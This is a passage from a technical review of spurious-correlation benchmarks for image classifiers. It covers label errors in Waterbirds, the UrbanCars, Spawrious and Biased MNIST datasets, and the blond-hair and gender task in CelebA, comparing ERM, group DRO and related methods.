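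ERM's worst-group accuracy on the same images can range from 6.7 to 60.0 per cent depending on the training regime alone. This range matters for judging what later corrections to the dataset achieved.

### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, reported two faults in the dataset and released a corrected version. One fault is that some landbirds are labelled "waterbird", which they attribute to similar species names. They do not list the species, but a table in a later paper probably identifies them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, built a new test from CUB, modelled on Waterbirds, and list a habitat label for every species. They label three plainly land-dwelling species "water": the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee.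 They label the Green-tailed Towhee "land", so the Eastern Towhee's label does not come from a deliberate decision about towhees.

All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds. A text search for those letters would produce these mistakes, but this explanation is a guess based only on the names.

The size of the smallest group gives some independent evidence that the original dataset has the same errors. CUB has about 30 official training photographs per species, and about 24 of these went into the Waterbirds training set. The smallest group is meant to be 5 per cent of the waterbirds, which would be about 52 images with 43 waterbird species and about 55 with 46, closer to the reported 56.

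If these are the three species, about 72 training images show landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds, around 6 per cent of all images with the waterbird label. About 68 of them have a water background, because the dataset's makers put 95 per cent of the birds labelled as waterbirds on water. In these 68 images the label matches the background but not the bird, so training on them rewards a model for relying on the background.

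In the test set, half of the wrongly labelled birds are on land, where the bird and the background both suggest "landbird" but the official label is "waterbird". These images make up about one in 15 of the group "waterbird on land", so a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93 per cent in that group. A network can score higher only by learning the wrong labels, which is possible because they are consistent within each species. Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent for group DRO, which leaves little room for improvement below this limit.

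The wrong labels may also have affected Just Train Twice, the method Liu and colleagues propose. It trains an ERM network, collects the training images that network misclassifies, and then trains a second network on data in which those images appear many times. On Waterbirds, the collected set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5 per cent), but these made up only 19.1 per cent of the set. The group figures in the paper imply that just over half of the set, around 135 images, were waterbirds on water, which are not a minority group. Up to half of these could be landbirds wrongly labelled as waterbirds. The true number may be much lower, because a network that relied on the background would classify landbirds on water as waterbirds, matching their wrong labels, and so they would not be collected.

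The mistake may do more damage in the new test by Wang and colleagues, who study methods for changing single answers in a model that handles both images and text. To find answers to change, they kept photographs for which two models gave a habitat that disagreed with the table. A model that rightly calls a Western Meadowlark a land bird therefore counts as wrong, and the editing method has to make it answer "water". As a result, the procedure favours photographs of the mislabelled species.

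This selection also reversed the usual correlation. Of the 208 photographs labelled "water" in the test stream, 190 have no water in the background. Some of these may be mislabelled landbirds, and others may be real waterbirds that the models misclassified because of the scene. After direct retraining on the stream, a model correctly classified 80.6 per cent of new photographs of "water" species with no water in the background, but only 60.9 per cent of those with water.

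### Birds already in the background

The other fault that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found is that some of the Places photographs already contain birds. A picture of a landbird pasted onto a lake may also contain ducks, so it shows both kinds of bird but has only one label.

If a landbird is pasted onto a background that already contains a waterbird, a classifier that ignored the scenery could still answer "waterbird", and this error would count as reliance on the background. Photographs of oceans and lakes probably show more visible birds than photographs of dense forest. If so, the fault mainly lowers accuracy on landbirds on water. In the results of Liu and colleagues, that group scored only 0.7 points higher than waterbirds on land, although it has more than three times as many training images. The extra birds could be one reason, and landbirds that resemble waterbirds, such as kingfishers,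 may be another.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the affected images by hand. Each remaining image has a single correct answer, but they also removed some of the images that a network was most likely to get wrong, so scores should rise even if the network relies on the background as much as before.

### How much the correction changed

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60 to 80.8 per cent after they fixed both faults. The 60 per cent figure is the one Sagawa and colleagues reported for the original data, so the two results come from different teams' networks as well as different versions of the dataset.

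| Results from | Version | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Original | 97.3 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 97.3 | 72.6 | 91.4 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected | 94.0 | 80.8 | 89.3 |

Liu and colleagues used the original splits and species lists, so the correction did not affect their ERM score of 72.6 per cent. The rise from that score is about 8 points instead of 21. This estimate is also imperfect, because Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, whereas the ERM network on the corrected data used no group labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also gives 60 per cent for ERM, and 83 per cent for group DRO with full group labels. Published scores on the original data therefore differ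 by about 13 points for ERM and 8 for group DRO.

The label errors in the test set cannot account for the whole rise. Even if the network with 60 per cent accuracy was marked wrong on every mislabelled bird in its worst group, leaving those images out would raise its score only to about 64 per cent. The other 17 points would have to come from cleaner training labels, the removal of images with extra birds, or different training settings.

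Correcting the labels probably also made the training task easier by weakening the correlation between bird type and background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe changing labels and removing images, but do not mention pasting the birds onto new scenes. If they kept the scenes, about 68 images moved from "waterbird on water" to "landbird on water". The latter, a minority group, would have grown by more than a third, from about 185 images to about 250, before any removals. Part of the improvement could then come from the weaker correlation rather than from less label noise.

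Average accuracy is another reason for caution, because it is lower on the corrected data (94.0 per cent) than on the original (97.3 per cent), although correct labels should raise it. The two teams must have trained the networks or calculated the average differently. Isolating the effect of the correction would require training the same network with the same settings on both versions.

The correction seems to leave less for new methods to improve. Group DRO's lead over ERM is 26 points in the results of Sagawa and colleagues, 19 in those of Liu and colleagues and 8.5 on the corrected data. MaskTune, proposed by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, covers the parts of each training image that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network for one more pass. It reached 86.4 per cent without group labels, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Group DRO reached 89.3 per cent with a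 standard deviation of 3.1, so these results barely distinguish the two methods.

### Noise from a group of 56 images

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, is too small to cover the variety within its class. The 46 species labelled "waterbird" have about 24 training images each. If the 5 per cent placed on land were chosen at random, about 13 species would have no training image on land, and most of the rest would have one or two. A network has to learn from these few images to recognise waterbirds on land backgrounds, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest.

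Sagawa and colleagues found that, with a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. They proposed a version of group DRO that adds a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smallest group even after its training loss has become low.

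The test set adds less noise. It has roughly 650 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 72.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is too small to explain the 12.6-point difference between the two ERM scores on the original data, but large enough to reverse the order of two methods that differ by a point or two.

The standard deviations usually reported come from training a network several times on the same released images, so they do not measure how much the score would change with a different choice of 56 birds. Running the generation script several times would show this, because each run makes a new selection.

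### Cut-out edges and the choice of scenes

Every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out, so a hard edge around the bird, unlike the background, is not correlated with the label and cannot serve as a shortcut. The edge may still help a network find the bird, or make the bird look unlike those in ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues did not test for either effect. Bersch and colleagues' results on other pasted objects suggest that edges do not fully explain the background's effect.

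An imprecise mask could cause a different problem by leaving a thin rim of the original photograph around the bird, such as a line of sea around a gull pasted onto a forest background. That rim would tend to match the true label in all four groups, including the minority ones, so a network that used it would look less dependent on the background than it is. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to affect the scores.

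Someone with an ordinary collection of photographs would not have the masks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does not use them in its main experiments. Instead, an annotator roughly marked the birds in 287 images, which took a little over four hours, and the method learned from these to separate bird from background in the rest.

Waterbirds has only four categories of scene, which is few for a test of reliance on background. All the land is forest, with no meadows, farmland, gardens or desert, and there are no categories for rivers, marshes or beaches. A network can use the shortcut if it can tell open water from dense trees, which it can probably do from colour and texture alone. The test scenes come from the same four categories as the training scenes. High worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a network can recognise birds in these scenes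 even when the bird and background don't match, but it gives no direct evidence about other backgrounds, such as a ploughed field behind a gull.

The narrow choice of backgrounds also makes some pairings unrealistic. A bamboo forest is an odd place for most of CUB's landbirds, and the Western Meadowlark, a grassland bird, never appears in grassland. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping CUB's original photographs and using a model to label whether any water was visible in each background, counting ponds, streams and waterfalls as well as lakes and oceans. Their photographs have natural backgrounds and no pasted edges, but they could not control how often each kind of bird appears with water.

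### Errors inherited from CUB

Waterbirds also inherits any errors in CUB's species labels. According to *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018), laypeople labelled the photographs without supervision from biologists. The team that built NABirds, a later dataset of North American birds, checked CUB's labels and found that about 4 per cent were wrong.

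Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, used the corrected names to make a cleaned version called CUB++. They also removed 119 training and 133 test photographs of birds that belong to none of the 200 species. All ten methods they tested became 2 to 3 points more accurate at naming the species. For each method, they trained five networks and counted the test photographs that all five got wrong. These made up 6 to 9 per cent of the original test set and 4 to 7 per cent of the cleaned one. Wrong names therefore explain some of these failures, but most remain after the correction.

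The effect on Waterbirds is probably smaller, because a wrong species name matters only if it moves the bird into the other class. Calling a Herring Gull a California Gull leaves it a waterbird, and people are more likely to confuse two gulls than a gull and a sparrow. The three wrongly classified species are a more serious problem because all their photographs are in the wrong class, including those that CUB names correctly.

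CUB could also affect the scores through pretraining. Networks tested on Waterbirds usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. If some of CUB's test photographs are also in ImageNet, the network has already trained on those birds, though against different backgrounds. This would raise accuracy for both ERM and group DRO, so it would distort the absolute scores more than the difference between the two methods.

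## Benchmarks with several shortcuts or generated images

Waterbirds is a special case because it has only two classes and one spurious attribute, the background, which has two values. A network that stops using the background has little left to use except the bird, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely on another. The pairing between classes and backgrounds can also be reversed in only one way.

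### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

Lynch and colleagues define two kinds of correlation that differ when there are more classes. In a one-to-one correlation, each class has its own value of the spurious attribute. The correlation between that value and its class is positive in training and negative at test. The first table shows one version of Spawrious, their dataset of generated dog pictures.

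| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Dirt |
| Dachshund | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Snow |
| Labrador | 97% dirt, 3% beach | 87% dirt, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Jungle |

All four breeds share the beach background, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The background in each test image was paired with a different breed in training, so a rule that uses only the background gets every test image wrong.

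A many-to-many correlation links a set of classes to a set of attribute values. In training, one set of breeds appears only on one set of backgrounds, and a second set of breeds appears only on a second set of backgrounds. At test time, the two sets of breeds swap backgrounds.

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
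| Dachshund | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |
| Corgi | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |

Here beach backgrounds appear in training with both bulldogs and dachshunds, so a rule based on background alone is right only half the time. A network can do better by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them. This mixed rule is always right in training and always wrong at test. With only two classes and two backgrounds, each set would have one member, so the two definitions would describe the same pairing.

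### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for testing two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car in the centre of a scene with another object on its right. The task is to classify the car's body type as "urban" (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or "country" (pickups, vans and SUVs). The background and the extra object each match the class in 95 per cent of training images, and they vary independently within each class.

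The images are composites, with cars from Stanford Cars, which covers 196 models, and scenes from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds for Waterbirds. Urban scenes include alleys and petrol stations, and country scenes are forest, field and desert roads. The urban objects are fire hydrants, parking meters and street signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep. According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the square around the car is half the image's width and the one around the object is a quarter. Li and colleagues also ran a detector over the scenes and discarded any that already contained people, cars or the extra objects. A similar check would have caught the birds in the backgrounds of Waterbirds.

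At least one label looks wrong. The Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible is labeled as a country car, while the coupé of the same model is labeled as urban. A text search for "van" may again be responsible, since "Vantage" contains it, although the coupé's name does too. The convertible is one of about 70 country models, so the effect must be small.

The training set has 4,000 images of each class. The table shows how the two cues combine and an ERM network's accuracy on each combination. The last column is derived from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

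| Background | Object | Training images | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches car | Matches car | 7,220 | about 99 |
| Conflicts | Matches car | 380 | 82.3 |
| Matches car | Conflicts | 380 | 86.4 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 20 | 28.4 |

Worst-group accuracy would reflect only the last row. Li and colleagues instead measure three gaps, each relative to the average accuracy weighted by the training frequencies (97.6 per cent for ERM). ERM's accuracy falls by 15.3 points when only the background conflicts (the background gap), by 11.2 points when only the object conflicts (the object gap), and by 69.2 points when both conflict.

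The third gap is far larger than the sum of the other two, because the car and the remaining cue often outweigh a single misleading one. Suppose the car contributes 1.0 towards the right answer, the background 0.8 and the object 0.7, and that a conflicting cue subtracts its value instead of adding it. The total is 0.9 if only the background conflicts and 1.1 if only the object does, so the network classifies both images correctly. If both conflict, the total is −0.5 and the network is wrong. A test that varies one cue at a time can therefore miss most of a network's reliance on shortcuts.

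### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues found that many methods reduced one gap while widening another, which they compare to the fairground game in the paper's title.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Learning from Failure | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
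| Just Train Twice, after one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes patches of one training image into another, nearly tripled the background gap. Group DRO with labels for one cue reduced that cue's gap and more than doubled the other's. This is probably because giving more weight to cars on the wrong background makes the background a poor predictor of the class, while the object still predicts it well and becomes the easiest cue available.

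The same two runs did improve worst-group accuracy, though. When both cues were misleading, group DRO was about 40 per cent accurate with background labels and about 41 per cent with object labels, compared with 28 per cent for ERM. Whether these methods made the network worse therefore depends on how often only one cue is misleading.

Labels for both cues help, but using them to balance the data can leave few images. One baseline discards images until all groups are the same size. With both sets of labels there are eight groups, and the smallest have ten images each, so the baseline kept 80 of the 8,000 images and its average accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent. With background labels alone, it kept about 800 images and reached 92.6 per cent, but its object gap was −36.4 points.

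When a method has to find the shortcut itself, the one it finds can depend on how long the network has trained. After one pass through the data, the ERM network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6 per cent of balanced validation images and with the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that an early network gets wrong, so it mostly corrects for the background if that network has trained for one pass, and for the object if it has trained for two. Adding a second bias-detecting network to Learning from Failure did not help either, and all three gaps were slightly worse than ERM's.

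Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds, images with swapped objects and unaltered images, then combines them according to the kind of change it detects. Its small gaps are impressive, but the method needs a list of the shortcuts in advance and uses the dataset's own masks to swap the parts from which each image was made. It shows that a network can be trained to stop relying on two known shortcuts at once, which is a weaker result than finding unknown ones.

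Some of the smaller increases may be chance. The supplement lists 500 test images, so each gap depends on about 125 of them and one image changes it by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues count AugMix, another augmentation, as worsening the object gap on a difference of 0.9 points (−12.1, compared with −11.2 for ERM). The figures are averages over six training runs, but all six used the same test images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a later study that uses UrbanCars, reports 1,000 test images. Li and colleagues released the code that builds the dataset but not the finished images, because Places does not own the copyright in its photographs, so copies of the dataset may differ.

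### Many cues and equally informative cues

Adding more cues to digit images is easy. Shrestha and colleagues made Biased MNIST, a different dataset from the coloured-background one of the same name. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) lists seven cues in it: the digit's colour, size and position, the type and colour of the background texture, and an accompanying letter and its colour. Each cue matches the digit in 70 per cent of training images, according to *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*.

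That is a weak correlation for any single cue, but the cues predict the digit better together. If they vary independently, at least four of the seven match the right digit in 87 per cent of images. Worst-group accuracy also becomes impractical, because ten digits and ten values per cue give 100 million possible groups, far more than the 50,000 training images could fill.

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* argues that real cues rarely have equal strength. Its Multi-Color MNIST dataset has two background colours in each image, one more strongly correlated with the digit than the other. Learning from Failure had the best results on the seven-cue dataset, but on this one it found only the more strongly correlated colour.

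Datasets with equally predictive cues can show which cue a network prefers. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made training sets in which every cue predicts the label perfectly. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. They call this a diagonal dataset because the images lie on the diagonal of the grid of all possible combinations. The test images cover the whole grid, so the class a network predicts for a small blue ellipse shows whether it is following size (class 1), shape (class 2) or colour (class 3).

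For a network $f$, with $K$ cues that each have $L$ values, the score for cue $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\right]$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with value $i_1$ of the first cue, $i_2$ of the second, and so on. A network that follows one cue completely scores 1 on it and $1/L$ on every other.

Scimeca and colleagues tested four cues in simple drawings of shapes, using three kinds of network and ten runs of each. The networks preferred colour every time, with a score near 100 per cent. In two of the networks, the other three cues scored at the chance level of 33.3 per cent. Without colour, the networks relied mainly on size. In photographs of faces, they favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue was as dominant as colour had been. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy on the diagonal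 images, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

They suggest that networks tend to rely on cues that are simple to compute. As a rough measure of simplicity, they looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue with a training error below 1 per cent. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The networks favoured the cues in the same order, with colour first. They also took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, added random noise to the parameters and retrained them. With more noise, the retrained networks relied more on colour, so solutions that use colour appear to occupy more of the parameter space.

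Experiments with coloured digits had already shown that models use colour as a shortcut for digit identity, but do not use digit identity as a shortcut for colour. The diagonal design ranks several cues at once, and unequal correlation cannot explain the ranking. The design does not measure robustness, because none of the cues is the correct one.

The ranking also depends on how the cues look in a particular dataset. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a background predicted the bird in front of it and how visible the background was. Both factors affected how much the networks relied on the background, even after pretraining on ImageNet. In the paper's maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, networks trained with a bird size of 40 per cent relied more on the background, while those trained with a size of 80 per cent relied more on the bird. The paste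 sizes in UrbanCars may therefore affect which shortcut ranks first, and enlarging a pasted object such as the cow could change the results for every method in the table.

### Spawrious

Spawrious has four breeds of dog, six kinds of background and 152,064 images, all generated by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Lynch and colleagues wrote a prompt template with slots for the breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. They chose similar breeds to make the task hard even without a misleading background. The dataset has six versions, with an easy, a medium and a hard one for each of the two kinds of correlation.

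The Spawrious paper gives several reasons for replacing Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task, in which gender correlates with blond hair in celebrity photographs. Both older datasets have only two classes, so random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and both have only one-to-one correlations. Group DRO already reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.5 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement. Balancing the classes in the older datasets removes much of the remaining difficulty, whereas Spawrious has equal class sizes from the start.

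The complaint about saturation is partly fair, though label errors explain part of the ceiling on Waterbirds. Scores on Spawrious are lower partly because it is a different kind of test. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and group DRO can give them more weight. In Spawrious, none of the breed-background pairs in the test sets occurs in training, so no reweighting can favour them. The many-to-many versions have no exceptions to the pairing.

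The table gives average test accuracy with a pretrained ResNet-50. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE are all designed to make the network's features similarly distributed across environments.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | medium | hard | Many-to-many, easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
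| IRM | 75.5 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 |

All methods scored 98 to 99 per cent when the test images paired breeds with the same backgrounds as the training images. The errors also suggest that the models relied on the background. In the hard one-to-one version, the test dachshunds stand on snow, as the Labradors did in training, and the most common mistake was to call a dachshund a Labrador.

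The difficulty labels are less dependable. Lynch and colleagues based them on ERM's performance and offer no theoretical reason for the differences. With the smaller ResNet-18, ERM's many-to-many scores fall from easy to hard (72.5, 51.4 and 47.0). With ResNet-50, however, ERM, CORAL and CausIRL scored lower on the medium version than on the hard one. Tuning may have contributed, because they tuned every method on the hard many-to-many version and reused the settings on the other two. The ranking of methods also changed with the network. MMD-AAE had the best average of the six with ResNet-18 and the second worst with ResNet-50.

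In the medium one-to-one version, the test corgis appear on snow, a background that no breed had in training. Snow is unfamiliar but not misleading for that quarter of the test set, so this version partly measures how well a network handles new backgrounds.

### What generation adds and what it costs

An image generator gives control over combinations that photographers rarely capture, such as a corgi in a jungle, without the edges left by pasting an object onto a new background. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) argues that generated faces avoid many background correlations that are hard to control in real photographs. Generation is also cheap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* spent $310.40 on 3,880 Stable Diffusion images to check 194 suspected correlations found in real model errors. Some of these images went into the benchmark, so it is partly synthetic even though it began with natural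 failures.

With generated images, it is less certain what each image shows. In Waterbirds, people photographed the birds and named the species, even if some names are wrong. In Spawrious, the label is the breed named in the prompt. The filter checked generated captions for keywords such as "dog", which confirms that there is a dog, but not that it is a corgi. The test scores offer some indirect reassurance. In the hard many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds share every training background, so 98 to 99 per cent accuracy on similar images means that the network can tell the two apart without the background.

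The network may not tell the breeds apart as a person would. The prompt template specifies black, brown or white fur whatever the breed, and some of those combinations are rare or unknown in real dogs. One attribute in the prompt may also change how another is drawn. If "snow" gave dogs a thicker coat or a bluish tint, part of the background cue would be on the dog, and replacing the scenery would not remove it. Nobody can rule this out from the prompts alone. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that generators still leave artefacts, so adding more generated images does not always make a model more accurate.

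In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues modified the Spawrious generator to make Pawrious, a simpler dataset with two classes (companion and working dogs) and two backgrounds (snow and jungle). In training, 90 per cent of companion dogs are on snow and 90 per cent of working dogs are in the jungle. The images are photorealistic, but the dataset returns to the single binary cue that Lynch and colleagues wanted to move away from. Eisenberg and colleagues' method, which predicts from named concepts in separate regions of the image, had a worst-group accuracy of 87.4 per cent on Pawrious and 72.0 per cent on Waterbirds. The generated set was easier, at least for this method.

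### More realistic or only harder

Real images contain several cues. Li and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "volleyball" class, where both the background and a co-occurring object can act as shortcuts. Alongside UrbanCars, they released a test set for another ImageNet shortcut, watermarks. UrbanCars is more realistic than Waterbirds in having more than one cue, and experiments on it revealed a side effect that a single-cue dataset could not have shown.

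More cues do not always make a task harder. *MiMu* (2025) found that networks relied heavily on planted backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. With both present, accuracy was between the levels for each cue alone, apparently because the networks shifted some of their reliance from the background to the watermark. *MiMu* also points out that the cues in UrbanCars have a fixed size and position, unlike those in ordinary photographs.

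The least realistic feature of UrbanCars is probably the independence of its two cues, the background and the object beside the car. In 9.5 per cent of the training images the two disagree, as when a cow stands in an alley or a parking meter on a forest road. In real photographs the objects depend on the place, so when a pickup drives into town, the scenery and the roadside objects change together. If they always changed together, both cues would conflict with the car in 400 of the 8,000 training images instead of 20, and neither would ever conflict alone. Background labels would then also identify the unusual objects, and the trade-off between the two gaps would disappear. Real cases must lie between these extremes. Independence is still useful for diagnosis, because it provides images in which only one cue conflicts with the car. Building the images from separate layers also helps, and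 *Inference Dynamics* uses those layers to replace the background without changing the car or the object.

Many-to-many correlations are harder to justify with an example. Lynch and colleagues imagine two groups of animals that swap territories in winter, so that a classifier trained on summer images is tested on each group in the other's surroundings. A complete swap must be rare, and a partial one would leave some familiar pairings in the test data. It seems more plausible that a real classifier would learn the mixed rule this design exposes, using the scene to narrow down the options and the animal to choose among them.

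Planted cues also cannot reproduce the ones that people do not notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines image encoders that pick up largely invisible traces of JPEG compression. Benchmark makers can balance backgrounds and roadside objects because they know about them, but the camera used or the quality at which a photograph was saved may leave a cue that no one thought to label.

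## Hair colour and gender in the CelebA faces

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities from the internet, released in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Eyeglasses", "Smiling" and "Wavy_Hair". Sagawa and colleagues turned CelebA into a shortcut benchmark by choosing "Blond_Hair" as the label to predict and "Male" as the spurious attribute. The correlation between the two already existed in photographs of celebrities, and the benchmark contains no pasted or generated content.

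### Group sizes and first results

Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official training, validation and test splits. *ExMap* lists the group sizes in all three, and Garg and colleagues give the same counts for the training split.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
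| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men make up about 0.9 per cent of the images in each of CelebA's training, validation and test sets. The same team could balance the Waterbirds test set by pasting more birds onto the rarer background, but had no way to produce more photographs of blond men.

| Regime | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
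|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50 passes through the data | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping, one pass | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing over ERM, because both had fitted almost every training image.

Every worst-group score in the table is a multiple of 1/180 (41.1 per cent is 74 out of 180), which suggests that the worst group was always the 180 blond men. One photograph changes the score by 0.56 points, so the difference between 86.7 and 88.3 per cent is three photographs.

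Early-stopped group DRO classified 85 more blond men correctly than standard ERM did, but its average accuracy was 3 points lower, or about 600 more errors over the whole test set. It made roughly eight more errors in the other groups for each additional blond man it classified correctly. The tree-shaped network of Garg and colleagues reached 86.1 per cent in the worst group without group labels, but its average was 88.4 per cent, not far above the 86.7 per cent that always answering "not blond" would achieve on the test images.

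### How well gender predicts hair colour

In the training set, 22,880 of 94,509 women are blond (24.2 per cent), compared with 1,387 of 68,261 men (2.0 per cent). The best guess from gender alone is therefore "not blond" for both. Guessing that all women are blond and all men are not is right only 55 per cent of the time, while always guessing "not blond" is right 85 per cent of the time. Gender therefore cannot replace hair colour in the way that background can replace bird type in Waterbirds, where the background alone gives the right answer for 95 per cent of training images.

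This also affects which groups count as minorities. Three quarters of the women are not blond, and non-blond women are the largest group, yet *Just Train Twice* names them as a minority alongside blond men. Garg and colleagues' tree, which tries to separate out the difficult images, put 73.3 per cent of blond men in its hard "blond" branch but only 28.7 per cent of non-blond women in its hard "not blond" branch.

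Gender can still decide unclear cases. Let $r$ be how many times more likely the visible hair is if the label is "blond" than if it is "not blond", and suppose that this does not depend on gender. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should answer "blond" when

$$r > \frac{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{gender})}{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{gender})}$$

The right-hand side is 3.1 for women and 48.2 for men, so if the hair in a photograph has an $r$ of 10, the best answer is "blond" for a woman and "not blond" for a man.

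The threshold for men is the product of two factors. The first reflects how rare the blond class is: there are 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond people. The second reflects how rare men are within that class. They make up 48.3 per cent of non-blond people but only 5.7 per cent of blond people, a ratio of 8.4. Reweighting the data removes one or both factors.

| Weighting of the training data | Accuracy of "women are blond, men are not" (%) | $r$ needed to call a man blond | $r$ needed to call a woman blond |
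|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 48.2 | 3.1 |
| Two classes count equally | 71 | 8.4 | 0.55 |
| Four groups count equally | 50 | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, the rare class and the rare group contribute about equally to the difficulty of recognising blond men. Balancing the classes makes blond men easier to recognise, but it also makes gender a better predictor of hair colour, because the best guess for a woman becomes "blond". A trained network does not follow these thresholds exactly, so the two contributions are only rough estimates.

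In a larger search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 47.8 per cent with ERM, 83.3 per cent when they sampled the four groups equally often, and 88.9 per cent with group DRO. Equal sampling gave most of the improvement, and group DRO classified only ten more photographs correctly in the worst group.

### What networks use besides hair colour

"Male" is only one of several labels a network could rely on. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found correlations across the whole dataset of −0.79 between "Male" and wearing lipstick, and −0.67 between "Male" and heavy make-up. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, note that blond hair correlates with heavy make-up and the label "Attractive" as well as with being female. A network that fails to recognise blond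 hair on men may be responding to the absence of make-up.

Group DRO works almost as well when trained with a label related to gender as with gender itself. Sagawa and colleagues replaced "Male" with "Wearing_Lipstick" and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with "Male" and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

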